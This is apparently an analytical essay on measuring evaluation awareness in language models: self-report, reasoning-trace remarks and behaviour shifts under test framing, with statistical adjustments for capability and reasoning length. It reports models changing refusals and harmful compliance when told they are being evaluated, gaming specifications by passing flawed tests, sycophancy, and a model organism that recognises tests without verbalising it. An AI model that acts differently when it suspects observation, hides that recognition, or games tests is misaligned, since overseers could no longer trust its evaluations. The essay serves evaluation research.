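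A second analysis, the LessWrong post *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, tracked the 32-billion-parameter model through training, running each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests eight times. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning traces mentioned that the request might be a test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning and dropped sharply after DPO. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts. The post builds on an earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that such remarks were almost twice as common in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3. The only difference between the two models is that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

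The post reports a fall after DPO in the larger model, whereas Heidari and colleagues found a slight increase. Their prompts tested honesty rather than willingness to do harm, which may explain the difference. The fall does not fit a simple capability account unless DPO made this model weaker, because developers add each training stage to improve the model, and a measure that followed capability should rise at each one.

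Training data explain part of the pattern. The post compares the example answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. A possible test was mentioned in 21% of the SFT answers, written by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO answers, from Qwen3-32B, and 1.6% of the rejected ones, from Qwen3-0.6B. A model that imitates the SFT answers will learn to mention possible tests regardless of its own abilities.

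The post attributes the fall in flagged remarks after DPO to their lower rate in the preferred answers. One commenter objected that DPO works on the contrast within each pair. The preferred answers contain more of these remarks than the rejected ones, so in a simple model of DPO the rate should rise. The cause of the fall therefore remains unclear. Another commenter pointed out that some of the remarks express suspicion that a user is probing the model's limits, which is different from suspecting a formal evaluation.

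Some of this evidence does favour capability. The three models that wrote the example answers responded to the same prompts, and the stronger ones mentioned tests more often. The two Qwen3 models differ about fifty-fold in size and fivefold in how often they mention tests, though they may also have been prompted differently. The rise during reinforcement learning also favours capability, since this stage trains models to give correct answers rather than to hold any attitude to testing. Another post, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reports that remarks about alignment evaluations increased during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. The reasoning-trace indicator therefore probably rises somewhat with capability, but training choices can easily outweigh this effect.

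### Behaviour under test framing

If the behavioural indicator followed capability, stronger models would shift their behaviour more when a prompt looks like a test, or at least shift it in a predictable direction. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, examined the size and direction of this shift in five open models. They wrote 20 requests, some harmful and some innocent, in two wordings each. Before each request they placed a notice saying that it was part of an internal safety evaluation, that a user had sent it in a live interaction, or that it was a standalone request. They sampled each combination seven times, which gave 840 answers per model. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, classified the answers without seeing the notice.

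The table shows the rate under the evaluation notice minus the rate under the live-interaction notice, in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Change in refusals | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | −15.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | −7.1 | 0.0 |

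Four of the five models refused less often when told that they were in an evaluation. OLMo 3 refused more often, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Its harmful compliance fell consistently, with no request showing the opposite pattern. The rank correlation between model size and the change in refusals is about −0.1, or about 0.1 ignoring the direction of the change. Five models are too few to establish that the true correlation is zero, but these results don't suggest a strong one.

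OLMo 3 has the highest score for refusals and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest when the score is a signed difference, but their positions are reversed when it is an absolute difference. Correlating these scores with self-report could therefore give a positive or a negative result from the same answers, depending on which difference is used.

Within the Llama family, the larger model's refusals changed about a third as much as the smaller model's, and its harmful compliance did not change. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a stronger model may respond more consistently across framings. In that case, the absolute measure would have a negative loading, and the behavioural indicator and self-report would move in opposite directions as capability increased.

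Post-training again had a large effect at a fixed size. Like the models from other families, the base version of OLMo 3 7B refused less often under the evaluation notice than under the live one, by 10.7 points. After post-training, it refused 4.3 points more often under the evaluation notice. Burnat and Davidson suspect that OLMo's training data contained many refusals of evaluation-style requests, but they did not examine it.

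The study is a pilot for a planned version with 480 requests. Its main weakness, apart from the small number of requests, is the grading. With Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, as the grader instead of Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo 3 still produced the fewest harmful answers under the evaluation notice, but most of the differences between families were no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5-32B judged whether an answer gave real help with the harmful task, whereas Llama Guard sometimes flagged a refusal because it named the dangerous topic. Empty answers also complicate the results, because Qwen2.5-32B counted them as refusals and about half of OLMo 3's answers to the more harmful requests were empty.

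The notice also mentions safety, so a model might respond to that word rather than to the statement that it is being tested. How strongly it responds to the word could depend more on its safety training than on its general ability.

### Do larger models represent tests more clearly?

The claim that evaluation awareness grows with scale rests largely on probes. A probe searches a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for a direction that separates test prompts from real ones. Probes are not among the three indicators, because they measure only whether information about testing is present in the model. A model may have that information without acting on it, reporting it or mentioning it in its reasoning. A trend in probe scores therefore cannot establish that any of the indicators follows capability.

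Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the activations on test prompts and on real ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They then sorted 400 new prompts with the probe and recorded the AUROC of the best layer. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 increased with model size along a curve they describe as a power law, in which each doubling of size multiplies that distance by the same factor.

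That curve was hard to check within families because only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes in the sample. The main analysis also left out the Qwen models, which did not show the expected increase with size. The paper cites earlier reports that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks.

Manek used the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts, but included six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2.

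| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

As model size increases, AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in the Qwen family, and falls steadily in Gemma 2. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between size and AUROC is about −0.5, and a one-billion-parameter model scores highest. Picking the best layer cannot explain the decline, because larger models usually have more layers and so would benefit more, if anything.

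Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the prompts. None could complete them from their opening words with any accuracy, and the prompts were less predictable to every model than comparable ones from the same source. Simple contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the irregular Qwen results, which weakens the case for excluding that family. An upward trend is not a general law, but it may still hold in some families or at larger sizes, since the two studies share few models and Manek's go no higher than 32 billion parameters.

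### The case that awareness is separate from capability

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that awareness is a distinct capability and that progress in language modelling or reasoning does not necessarily improve it. Its 14,381 items cover 15 functions, grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. One function, stage judgement, is close to the self-report indicator. In it, a model judges whether its answer to a given text would probably be used to evaluate its abilities.

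The overall results resemble those of other benchmarks. The 18 models scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100, and larger and more advanced models tended to score higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-Thinking, while older or smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-8B generally scored lower.

Li, Xu and colleagues support treating the four headings separately by pointing out that models differ more under each heading than they do overall. The standard deviation across models is between 6.8 and 9.6 points for the individual headings, but 6.5 for the average of all four. However, an average nearly always varies less than its parts, and how much less depends on how strongly the parts correlate. If the four headings were unrelated, the standard deviation of their average would be only about 4 or 5 points. A value of 6.5 implies a typical correlation between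 headings of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, similar to the correlations between human intelligence tests. This is consistent with a strong general factor alongside real differences between the headings.

A finding about the whole benchmark would not show whether evaluation awareness is separate from capability either. Stage judgement contributes one-sixteenth of the total score, and the other functions include planning, causal inference and knowledge of cultural norms, so a model could have an unusual profile on the benchmark without being unusually good at recognising tests. On a smaller set of questions that 36 people also answered, stage judgement was the only function on which the median model outperformed all three groups of human participants. To show that this skill is separate from capability, a researcher would need to find differences in stage judgement among models with equal scores on ordinary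 benchmarks.

### Which indicators meet the requirement

Self-report is the only indicator that we can say with any confidence follows capability, and only when researchers score it as accuracy in recent frontier models. The reasoning trace follows capability weakly and inconsistently. There is no good evidence that the behavioural indicator does, and in the one model family with two sizes, the behavioural shift was smaller in the larger model.

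As a rough illustration, suppose that self-report has a loading of 0.75 on capability, the reasoning trace 0.3 and behaviour 0.1. The first value is the correlation with release date among the closed models in *EvalDetectBench*, and the other two are guesses consistent with the mixed results above. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.23 between self-report and the reasoning trace, 0.08 between self-report and behaviour, and 0.03 between the reasoning trace and behaviour. A strong correlation between behaviour and either of the other indicators would need another explanation, such as a shared construct, similar training or a common method of measurement.

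## Verbosity and other effects of the measuring method

A model that writes more has more chances to mention a test. Graders usually flag a reasoning trace if it contains at least one remark about testing, so a verbose model can score higher than a terse one even when both are equally likely to suspect a test. If verbosity also affects refusals or answers to direct questions, it will make the indicators agree across models.

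### How length raises the reasoning-trace indicator

Suppose that each sentence of a trace mentions a test with probability p, independently of the others. A trace of n sentences then has at least one mention with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, that is 4.9% at 50 sentences and 39.4% at 500. A model with p = 0.004 that writes 50 sentences reaches only 18.2%, so it would rank below a model with p = 0.001 that writes 500, even though it is four times as likely to mention a test in any given sentence.

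Using the AUROC instead of the rate does not remove the effect of trace length. Suppose a model mentions testing with probability 0.002 per sentence on test items and 0.0005 on real ones. In 50-sentence traces, it mentions testing on 9.5% of test items and 2.5% of real ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.54. In 500-sentence traces, the shares rise to 63.2% and 22.1% and the AUROC to 0.71, although the per-sentence probabilities are the same.

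The chance that a sentence mentions a test depends heavily on the prompt and on what the model has already written. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, cut reasoning traces by Qwen3-32B just before a remark about testing and let the model continue. It made the same kind of remark again in 66% of the continuations, often in the first sentence.

This makes length matter less than the formula implies. If p is 0.01 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.001, but the share of traces with a mention rises from about 4% at 50 sentences to about 10% at 500. Making traces ten times longer therefore multiplies that share by about 2.5 instead of eight.

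### How length could reach the other indicators

Length can create agreement only if it affects at least two indicators. As with capability, its contribution to the correlation between two indicators is the product of its correlations with each. If length correlates with one indicator at 0.6 and another at 0.5, it alone produces a correlation of 0.30. If the second correlation is only 0.1, length contributes 0.06 and mainly adds noise that hides real agreement.

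Verbosity can affect the self-report indicator when the model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to find a clue in the transcript, or to become suspicious without one. Requiring an immediate "yes" or "no" prevents this, but may also lower accuracy.

Longer reasoning may also change what a model does. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often models score well by unintended means, such as writing code to pass a test case that is itself wrong. All six models with adjustable reasoning did this more often at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them and every model showed the opposite trend in at least one setting. The behavioural indicator is partly protected from such effects because it is the difference in a behaviour,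 such as refusal rate, between two versions of a task. It changes only if longer reasoning affects one version more than the other.

Length can also affect any indicator that depends on a judge model. A judge that wrongly flags one sentence in 5,000 will flag 1% of 50-sentence texts and 9.5% of 500-sentence texts.

### Evidence on effort, length and remarks about testing

Gema and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how the length of reasoning affects what graders find in it, though they studied how models respond to users' views rather than to tests. Among answers that followed the user's views, they measured the share in which the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. In both sizes of GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI, this share rose with reasoning effort in every condition, while the share of answers that followed the user's views barely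 changed. They could not tell whether the longer traces contained more real decisions, more stock phrases or just more text for the grader to score.

Other models did not show the same pattern. Going from medium to high effort made the larger GPT-OSS model's traces about six times as long, and the share of all cases in which it followed a preference without recording the decision fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. That share hardly changed in DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, whose traces grew by at most 1.5 and 2.7 times respectively. Both models also had lower shares than GPT-OSS at high effort, despite writing shorter traces. Applying the same length correction to every model would therefore be wrong for some of them.

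In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse effect, how test-like wording changes length. They gave GPT-OSS-20B matched exam-like and casual versions of tasks. On arithmetic problems, the exam-like version lengthened the reasoning by an average of 363 characters at medium effort and 296 at high. In another comparison, telling the model that someone would review its reasoning lengthened the reasoning by 1,100 to 1,300 characters.

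However, the exam-like prompts also asked the model to show its steps, while the casual ones asked for only the final answer. Following these instructions could explain the whole difference, even if the model did not recognise a test. Ahmed and colleagues' "Evaluation Awareness Index" averages the increase in reasoning length, the increase in hedging and the drop in number-only answers. They did not count remarks about testing. Because the index includes length, a correlation between it and the reasoning-trace indicator could come from length alone.

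Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a cleaner contrast. They asked each question in two versions, telling the model in one that its answer would be scored for correctness and in the other that a friend was asking casually. Neither version asked for steps. Three of the five models wrote answers of about the same length to both versions. Under the test wording, Qwen3-30B wrote 22% less and Llama-4-Scout wrote 55% more. Test-like wording therefore does not reliably lengthen a model's output.

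The same study steered models, which means adding a chosen direction to their activations as they write. Steering along a direction for "computational effort" cut Qwen3-30B's output by 28% and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 81% to 88%. The study had a separate direction for evaluation awareness, so these changes should not be attributed to awareness. Steering towards awareness made answers from two of the models less formal, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Their awareness score counts features such as section headers and mathematical notation and subtracts points for contractions, so it measures exam-like style, not remarks about testing.

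Even if steering changed both response length and remarks about being evaluated, it would not show why both changed. When adding one direction changes two things, the first change may have caused the second, or the direction may have affected each separately. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) makes this point about refusals.

No published study appears to report how the rate of remarks about testing changes with the length of a model's reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied effort and looked for such remarks, but they report effort results only for exploits, and they found visible remarks to be extremely rare. The rates from Gema and colleagues in the previous section pool all the effort settings a model offers. Such remarks were almost twice as common in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3, but when remarks are rare, doubling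 the length of the reasoning would be enough to nearly double their rate. Interpreting that difference therefore requires knowing the reasoning lengths of both models.

### Four ways to adjust for length

The simplest adjustment is to divide by length, for example by counting mentions per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The invented models below show how much the result depends on what the researcher counts. Each sentence has 20 tokens, so 50 sentences make 1,000 tokens. For models A and B, every sentence has a 0.001 probability of mentioning a test. Models C and D mention a test only in the opening sentence, and they do so in 10% of traces.

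| Model | Sentences per trace | Traces with a mention | Traces with a mention, per 1,000 tokens | Mentions per 1,000 tokens | Traces with a mention in the first 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| B | 500 | 39.4% | 3.9% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| C | 50 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| D | 500 | 10% | 1% | 0.01 | 10% |

When every mention is counted, A and B correctly get the same score. But most graders give only one verdict per trace, and dividing that verdict by length makes the verbose model B look slightly less aware than A. Both methods fail for C and D, whose scores differ tenfold after the length adjustment even though the models have the same habit. Counting every mention also gives extra weight to a model that repeatedly mentions the same suspicion.

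Giving every model the same reasoning budget removes the need to divide by length, but developers' settings are not equivalent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could set budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's models offered only levels such as "low" and "high". Gema and colleagues found that changing GLM 5.2's effort setting barely changed the length of its traces. A model may also stop well before reaching its budget. Grading only the first 50 sentences of every trace, as in the last column of the table, gives every model with long enough traces the same number of sentences in which to express suspicion, but it misses models that become suspicious later.

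Traces from different models are hard to match by length. If one model usually writes 50 sentences and another 500, the traces of equal length will be the first model's longest and the second's shortest, probably on different prompts. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) offers a better method by holding the plan of the reasoning fixed and varying only the number of words used to carry it out. In ordinary samples from one small Qwen model, longer traces were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25, because the model wrote more on attempts that were going badly. With the plan fixed, the relationship nearly disappeared. The study measured accuracy, but the same design could show whether extra words alone produce more remarks about testing.

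A researcher can also keep all the traces and include length as a covariate, a variable whose influence a statistical model estimates and removes. The length formula suggests a suitable form. If P is the share of traces with a mention, then

log(−log(1 − P)) = log n + log(−log(1 − p))

Within one model, a regression of the left-hand side on log n should therefore have a slope of 1 if every sentence carries the same risk, and 0 if length is irrelevant. The earlier example, in which only a tenth of the prompts ever draw a remark, gives a slope of about 0.4. Researchers can estimate the slope separately for each model, to allow for differences like those between GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, and then compare all the models at the same length. Repeated runs on the same prompt are the best data for this, because difficult or strange prompts may cause both longer reasoning and more suspicion. If the models'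 trace lengths do not overlap, the comparison relies on extrapolation.

### When reasoning causes recognition

All four adjustments treat length as a nuisance, but a model may need to reason at length to recognise a test. It might notice only after 200 sentences that a company's emails contradict one another and conclude that the scenario is staged. Recognition can also lengthen a trace, because a model that suspects a test may then debate what the evaluator wants. In either case, adjusting for length removes part of the real effect.

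Controlling for reasoning length can change the result considerably. If self-report and reasoning-trace measures correlate at 0.50 across models, and each correlates with length at 0.60, the partial correlation controlling for length is 0.22. This is the better estimate of shared awareness if length matters only because it gives a model more chances to remark on being tested and a judge more text to flag. But if longer reasoning enables a model to recognise tests, the adjustment removes much of what the researcher wanted to measure.

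Zhuang and Aranguri's cut traces offer some evidence on this. When a trace was cut immediately before the remark, Qwen3-32B usually made the remark again, which suggests that the prompt and the earlier reasoning had already made it likely. But the reasoning that led to the remark may have been left in the trace. A more informative experiment would cut each trace at several points, starting near the beginning, and ask the model at each point whether the interaction is a test. If the AUROC of the answers rises as the model reasons, reasoning improves recognition. If it stays flat while unprompted remarks accumulate, longer traces only give the model more room to express what it has already recognised.

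Until someone runs such an experiment, it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without adjusting for length. When length raises both indicators, the unadjusted figure counts all the agreement related to length as awareness, and the adjusted figure counts none of it.

### A tendency to answer "test"

Some models may answer "test" to almost everything. If researchers score indicators as rates, this tendency can create false agreement. Such a model will say "yes" when asked directly whether it is being tested and will also mention tests in its reasoning about real requests, so it will rank high on both indicators without distinguishing tests from real use on either.

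Scoring by AUROC removes this false agreement but can hide real agreement when the answers are only "yes" or "no". A model that labels 60% of test items and 10% of real ones as tests has an AUROC of 0.75. If a bias toward "yes" turns half of its "no" answers into "yes", it labels 80% of test items and 55% of real ones as tests, and its AUROC drops to 0.625. When models differ in this bias, their self-report scores differ for reasons unrelated to recognition, which weakens the correlation with other indicators.

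The bias may come from sycophancy, or at least from training that rewards agreement. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy raised measured evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A sycophantic model might both accept a questioner's suggestion that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour to suit an apparent evaluator, in which case self-report and behaviour would agree because of sycophancy.

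Research on risk-taking suggests that models' self-reports can agree partly because they all come from answering direct questions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) looked for directions that change models' reported appetite for risk and directions that change the risks they take. Directions of the same kind resembled one another much more than they resembled directions of the other kind. Part of the overlap among self-reports seemed to come from the process of answering, although the intervention that pointed to this also disturbed the models' ordinary answers. If evaluation awareness works the same way, two self-report questions could agree closely and still predict little about behaviour, much as benchmarks can correlate because they share a format.

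### Lenient and strict judges

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model raises all the rates but barely changes the ranking. Leniency distorts the ranking when it depends on a model's style. In Zhuang and Aranguri's study, GPT-5-mini's first round of grading sometimes flagged traces in which the model believed its task was to administer an evaluation. After a second round removed these false positives, the grader agreed with a human on 36 of 40 traces (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

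Gema and colleagues had two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, apply the same instructions to every trace. GPT-5.6-Luna found more recorded decisions to follow a preference than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in all 15 models, but the two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.85. If judges disagree this much about remarks on testing, and their errors are independent, random disagreement between them would lower the measured correlation between indicators only slightly. A true correlation of 0.60 with a perfectly measured indicator would appear as about 0.55 (0.60 times the square root of 0.85).

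Errors that both judges share are more serious because comparing the judges cannot reveal them. If the instructions lead every judge to score formal or cautious language as suspicion of a test, models that write that way will score high on every indicator those judges grade, and the indicators will agree for reasons unrelated to awareness. Using different judges and instructions for answers than for reasoning would reduce this risk, as would checking a sample by hand for every model instead of just one.

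### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Most closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore describe their count of remarks about testing as a lower bound. Undercounting these remarks mostly hides real agreement between measures, because many of the most capable models are closed, and *EvalDetectBench* found that the best closed models also score highest on self-report.

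For example, suppose four models have evenly spaced self-report scores and, from the lowest score to the highest, mention tests in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of their full traces. The correlation between the two measures is 1. If the top two models are closed and their summaries omit three-quarters of these remarks, the visible rates are 2%, 4%, 1.5% and 2%, and the correlation falls to −0.29. Hidden reasoning can also create false agreement if the closed models score low on the other indicator, for instance because their developers trained them to behave consistently. Researchers should record missing reasoning as missing, not as zero, and calculate correlations separately for models with full traces.

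Even a full reasoning trace can omit a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to infer testing from the prompt without mentioning it in its reasoning. A marker in the model's output revealed this recognition, appearing more often when the system prompt mentioned an evaluation and almost never when the prompt denied one. For such a model, the reasoning-trace indicator would be close to zero regardless of trace length or judge, even though the model's behaviour would still depend on whether it inferred a test.

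Ordinary models may also differ in how readily they express what they recognise. Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the internal pattern that separates test prompts from real ones. Their judge's average awareness score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to about 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B but only about 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The steering doses may not be equivalent across the two sizes. If they are, the same degree of internal recognition could lead to different rates of remarks about being tested, and models that recognise tests equally well would appear to differ.

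## Adjusting a cross-model correlation for capability

A partial correlation is the correlation between two measures after removing what each shares with a third. Researchers can use it to check whether two indicators of evaluation awareness agree more than general capability alone would explain. If the measure of capability is poor, some of capability's influence remains in the result, but even with a perfect measure, the adjustment can remove real differences in awareness.

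### Calculating a partial correlation

Let r_AB be the correlation between self-report (A) and the reasoning trace (B), and let r_AG and r_BG be their correlations with capability. The partial correlation is

r_AB·G = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce from the raw correlation. The denominator rescales the result, because each indicator varies less once the part that follows capability is removed. If capability is the only link between the indicators with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their raw correlation is 0.56 and their partial correlation is zero. If the parts that don't follow capability also correlate at 0.6, the raw correlation is 0.82 and the partial correlation is 0.6.

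The formula assumes straight-line relationships, which are unlikely when scores level off near the top or bottom of a scale. A rank-based version needs only a roughly steady rise or fall:

1. Rank the models on capability and on each indicator, giving tied models their average rank.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts each indicator's ranks from the capability ranks.
3. Subtract each predicted rank from the actual one to get a residual.
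4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

The table applies these steps to six invented models.

| Model | Capability rank | Self-report rank | Reasoning-trace rank | Self-report residual | Reasoning-trace residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.06 | −0.94 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
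| U | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The two indicators' ranks correlate at 0.83, but their residuals correlate at only 0.20. Most of the agreement came from both indicators ranking weak models low and strong models high.

Researchers differ on how to correlate the residuals in the last step. An ordinary correlation gives 0.20 here, while ranking the residuals again first gives 0.26. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the audit of agent-safety benchmarks, ranks them again. For one pair of measures across 18 models, ranking again gave 0.41 and the ordinary correlation gave 0.49, so a paper should state which method it used.

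A partial correlation that controls for capability tests whether models in this sample that score higher on one indicator than their capability score predicts also tend to do so on the other. Such a tendency could reflect a shared construct, but it could also come from a shared grader or similar training. Even without it, the indicators may still measure awareness, because awareness may itself depend on capability.

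### When the composite measures capability poorly

No benchmark composite measures capability perfectly. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from capability. Measurement error multiplies the composite's correlations with other variables by the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, the loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 appear as correlations of 0.67 and 0.59. Their product is 0.39, so the adjustment subtracts only 0.39 from a correlation of 0.56 when it should subtract the full 0.56. The partial correlation is then 0.28, even though the indicators share only capability. It would be 0.12 with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.39 with a reliability of 0.5.

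With few models, a researcher could not tell this false result from zero. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r to artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 4) when there are n models and one covariate. For 15 models and a partial correlation of 0.28, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.71. With 60 models, it would run from about 0.03 to 0.50. Because that interval excludes zero, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the indicators agree more than capability explains.

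Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem by simulating 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Days with the same rating still differed in temperature, and the hotter ones had more sales and deaths. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation remained statistically significant after adjusting for ratings in 92% of the simulations.

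Collecting more data makes such errors more frequent. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, the false-positive rate is 48% instead of the intended 5% when there are 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4. With 30 observations, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, it is 7%. Small studies of language models are therefore less likely to find false agreement that is statistically significant, but only because they have little power to detect any effect.

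Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with the relationships between the underlying properties. When the reliability can't be estimated from the data, they suggest trying a range of assumed values. With one covariate, this means dividing r_AG and r_BG by the square root of the assumed reliability before using the formula. The table shows the results for the observed correlations of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.59.

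| Assumed reliability of the composite | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 |

The same data support positive, zero or negative agreement, depending on how reliable the composite is assumed to be. A researcher who reports such a table can at least say how reliable the composite must be for the conclusion to hold.

Published reliabilities can make capability composites look like better controls than they are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* estimated the consistency of two benchmarks by splitting each one's questions into random halves and comparing models' scores on the halves. The estimates were 0.96 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.97 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures mean that other questions of the same kind would rank the models similarly, but they do not show how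 well the benchmarks measure the ability that affects the indicators, such as following a long transcript of an agent at work. If a perfectly consistent knowledge test correlates with that ability at 0.84, its reliability for this purpose is only 0.84², or about 0.7.

### When recognition is itself a capability

Now suppose that the composite measures capability perfectly and that both indicators measure recognition of tests, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. The indicators again correlate at 0.56, but this time all their agreement comes from awareness. Suppose also that stronger models recognise tests better, so that recognition correlates with capability at 0.84. The indicators then correlate with the composite at 0.67 and 0.59, and their partial correlation, controlling for the composite, is 0.28.

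These numbers are the same as in the previous example, where capability was the only cause and the composite was unreliable. The true value there was zero, so 0.28 was too high. Here the indicators do share a construct, and 0.28 understates their agreement by half. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the three correlations, however many models they test. If capability completely determined recognition, the partial correlation would be zero even though both indicators measured awareness.

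In epidemiology, overadjustment is adjustment that increases bias. A common example is adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) stress in *Not always towards the null* that researchers can identify overadjustment only relative to the quantity they want to estimate. Adjusting for capability is correct if the question is whether equally capable models differ in a way that both indicators detect, but wrong if the question is how far both indicators reflect recognition of tests, whatever its source.

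Adjusting for capability can raise a correlation between indicators, although many researchers regard adjustment as cautious because they expect it to shrink a result. Smit and colleagues show that adjusting for a mediator can enlarge an effect or reverse its sign. In their simulation of education and breast cancer, the total effect of higher education was a 2-percentage-point increase in risk. Adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points because it removed the benefit of educated women smoking less. Similarly, if two indicators have loadings of −0.5 and 0.7 on capability, the product of those loadings, −0.35, almost cancels a separate construct's contribution of 0.36 to their correlation. Adjusting for capability then raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.58.

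Recognising a test may also change a model's benchmark scores, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp. The capability composite would then be partly an effect of awareness, and adjusting for it would remove some of the variation in awareness even if general capability had no influence on recognition.

It is also hard to say what remains after the adjustment. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) warn in *The Perils of Partialling* that once researchers remove the variance a measure shares with others, they may no longer know what construct it represents. A self-report score adjusted for capability may reflect how suspicious a model is, or which example answers its developer used in training, more than its skill at recognising tests. If close reading and knowledge of many benchmarks are central to that skill, the adjustment could remove it and leave mostly the other influences.

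A more specific covariate would reduce the problem. One option is each model's accuracy on a different judgment about the same transcripts, such as whether the user is a child or an adult. Adjusting for that accuracy would remove general skill at judging transcripts but keep most of the skill specific to recognizing tests. If the indicators still agreed after this adjustment but not after adjusting for a broad capability composite, that would suggest that they reflect a shared ability to recognize tests and that this ability rises with capability. No published study of evaluation awareness appears to have made this comparison.

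### Which measure of capability to use

Five covariates are plausible.

| Covariate | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Public for open models | Ignores training data and later training; secret for most closed models |
| Training compute | Reflects the amount of data as well as size | Researchers often have to estimate it; ignores how well the developer used it |
| Release date | Known for almost every model | Treats small and large models from the same month as equal |
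| Benchmark composite | Measures performance directly | Depends on the choice of benchmarks and includes their errors |
| Latent factor | Separates what benchmarks share from the errors of each one | Needs many models and a suitable statistical model |

Parameter count is the easiest proxy for capability to obtain for open models, but it is a weak one. In Kearns's sample of open models, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task, and 47% of the variance in the dominant factor from a standard factor analysis of those scores. If that factor represents capability, size measures capability with a reliability of about 0.47. In the running example, adjusting for size would then reduce the correlation only from 0.56 to about 0.40, even if capability were its only cause.

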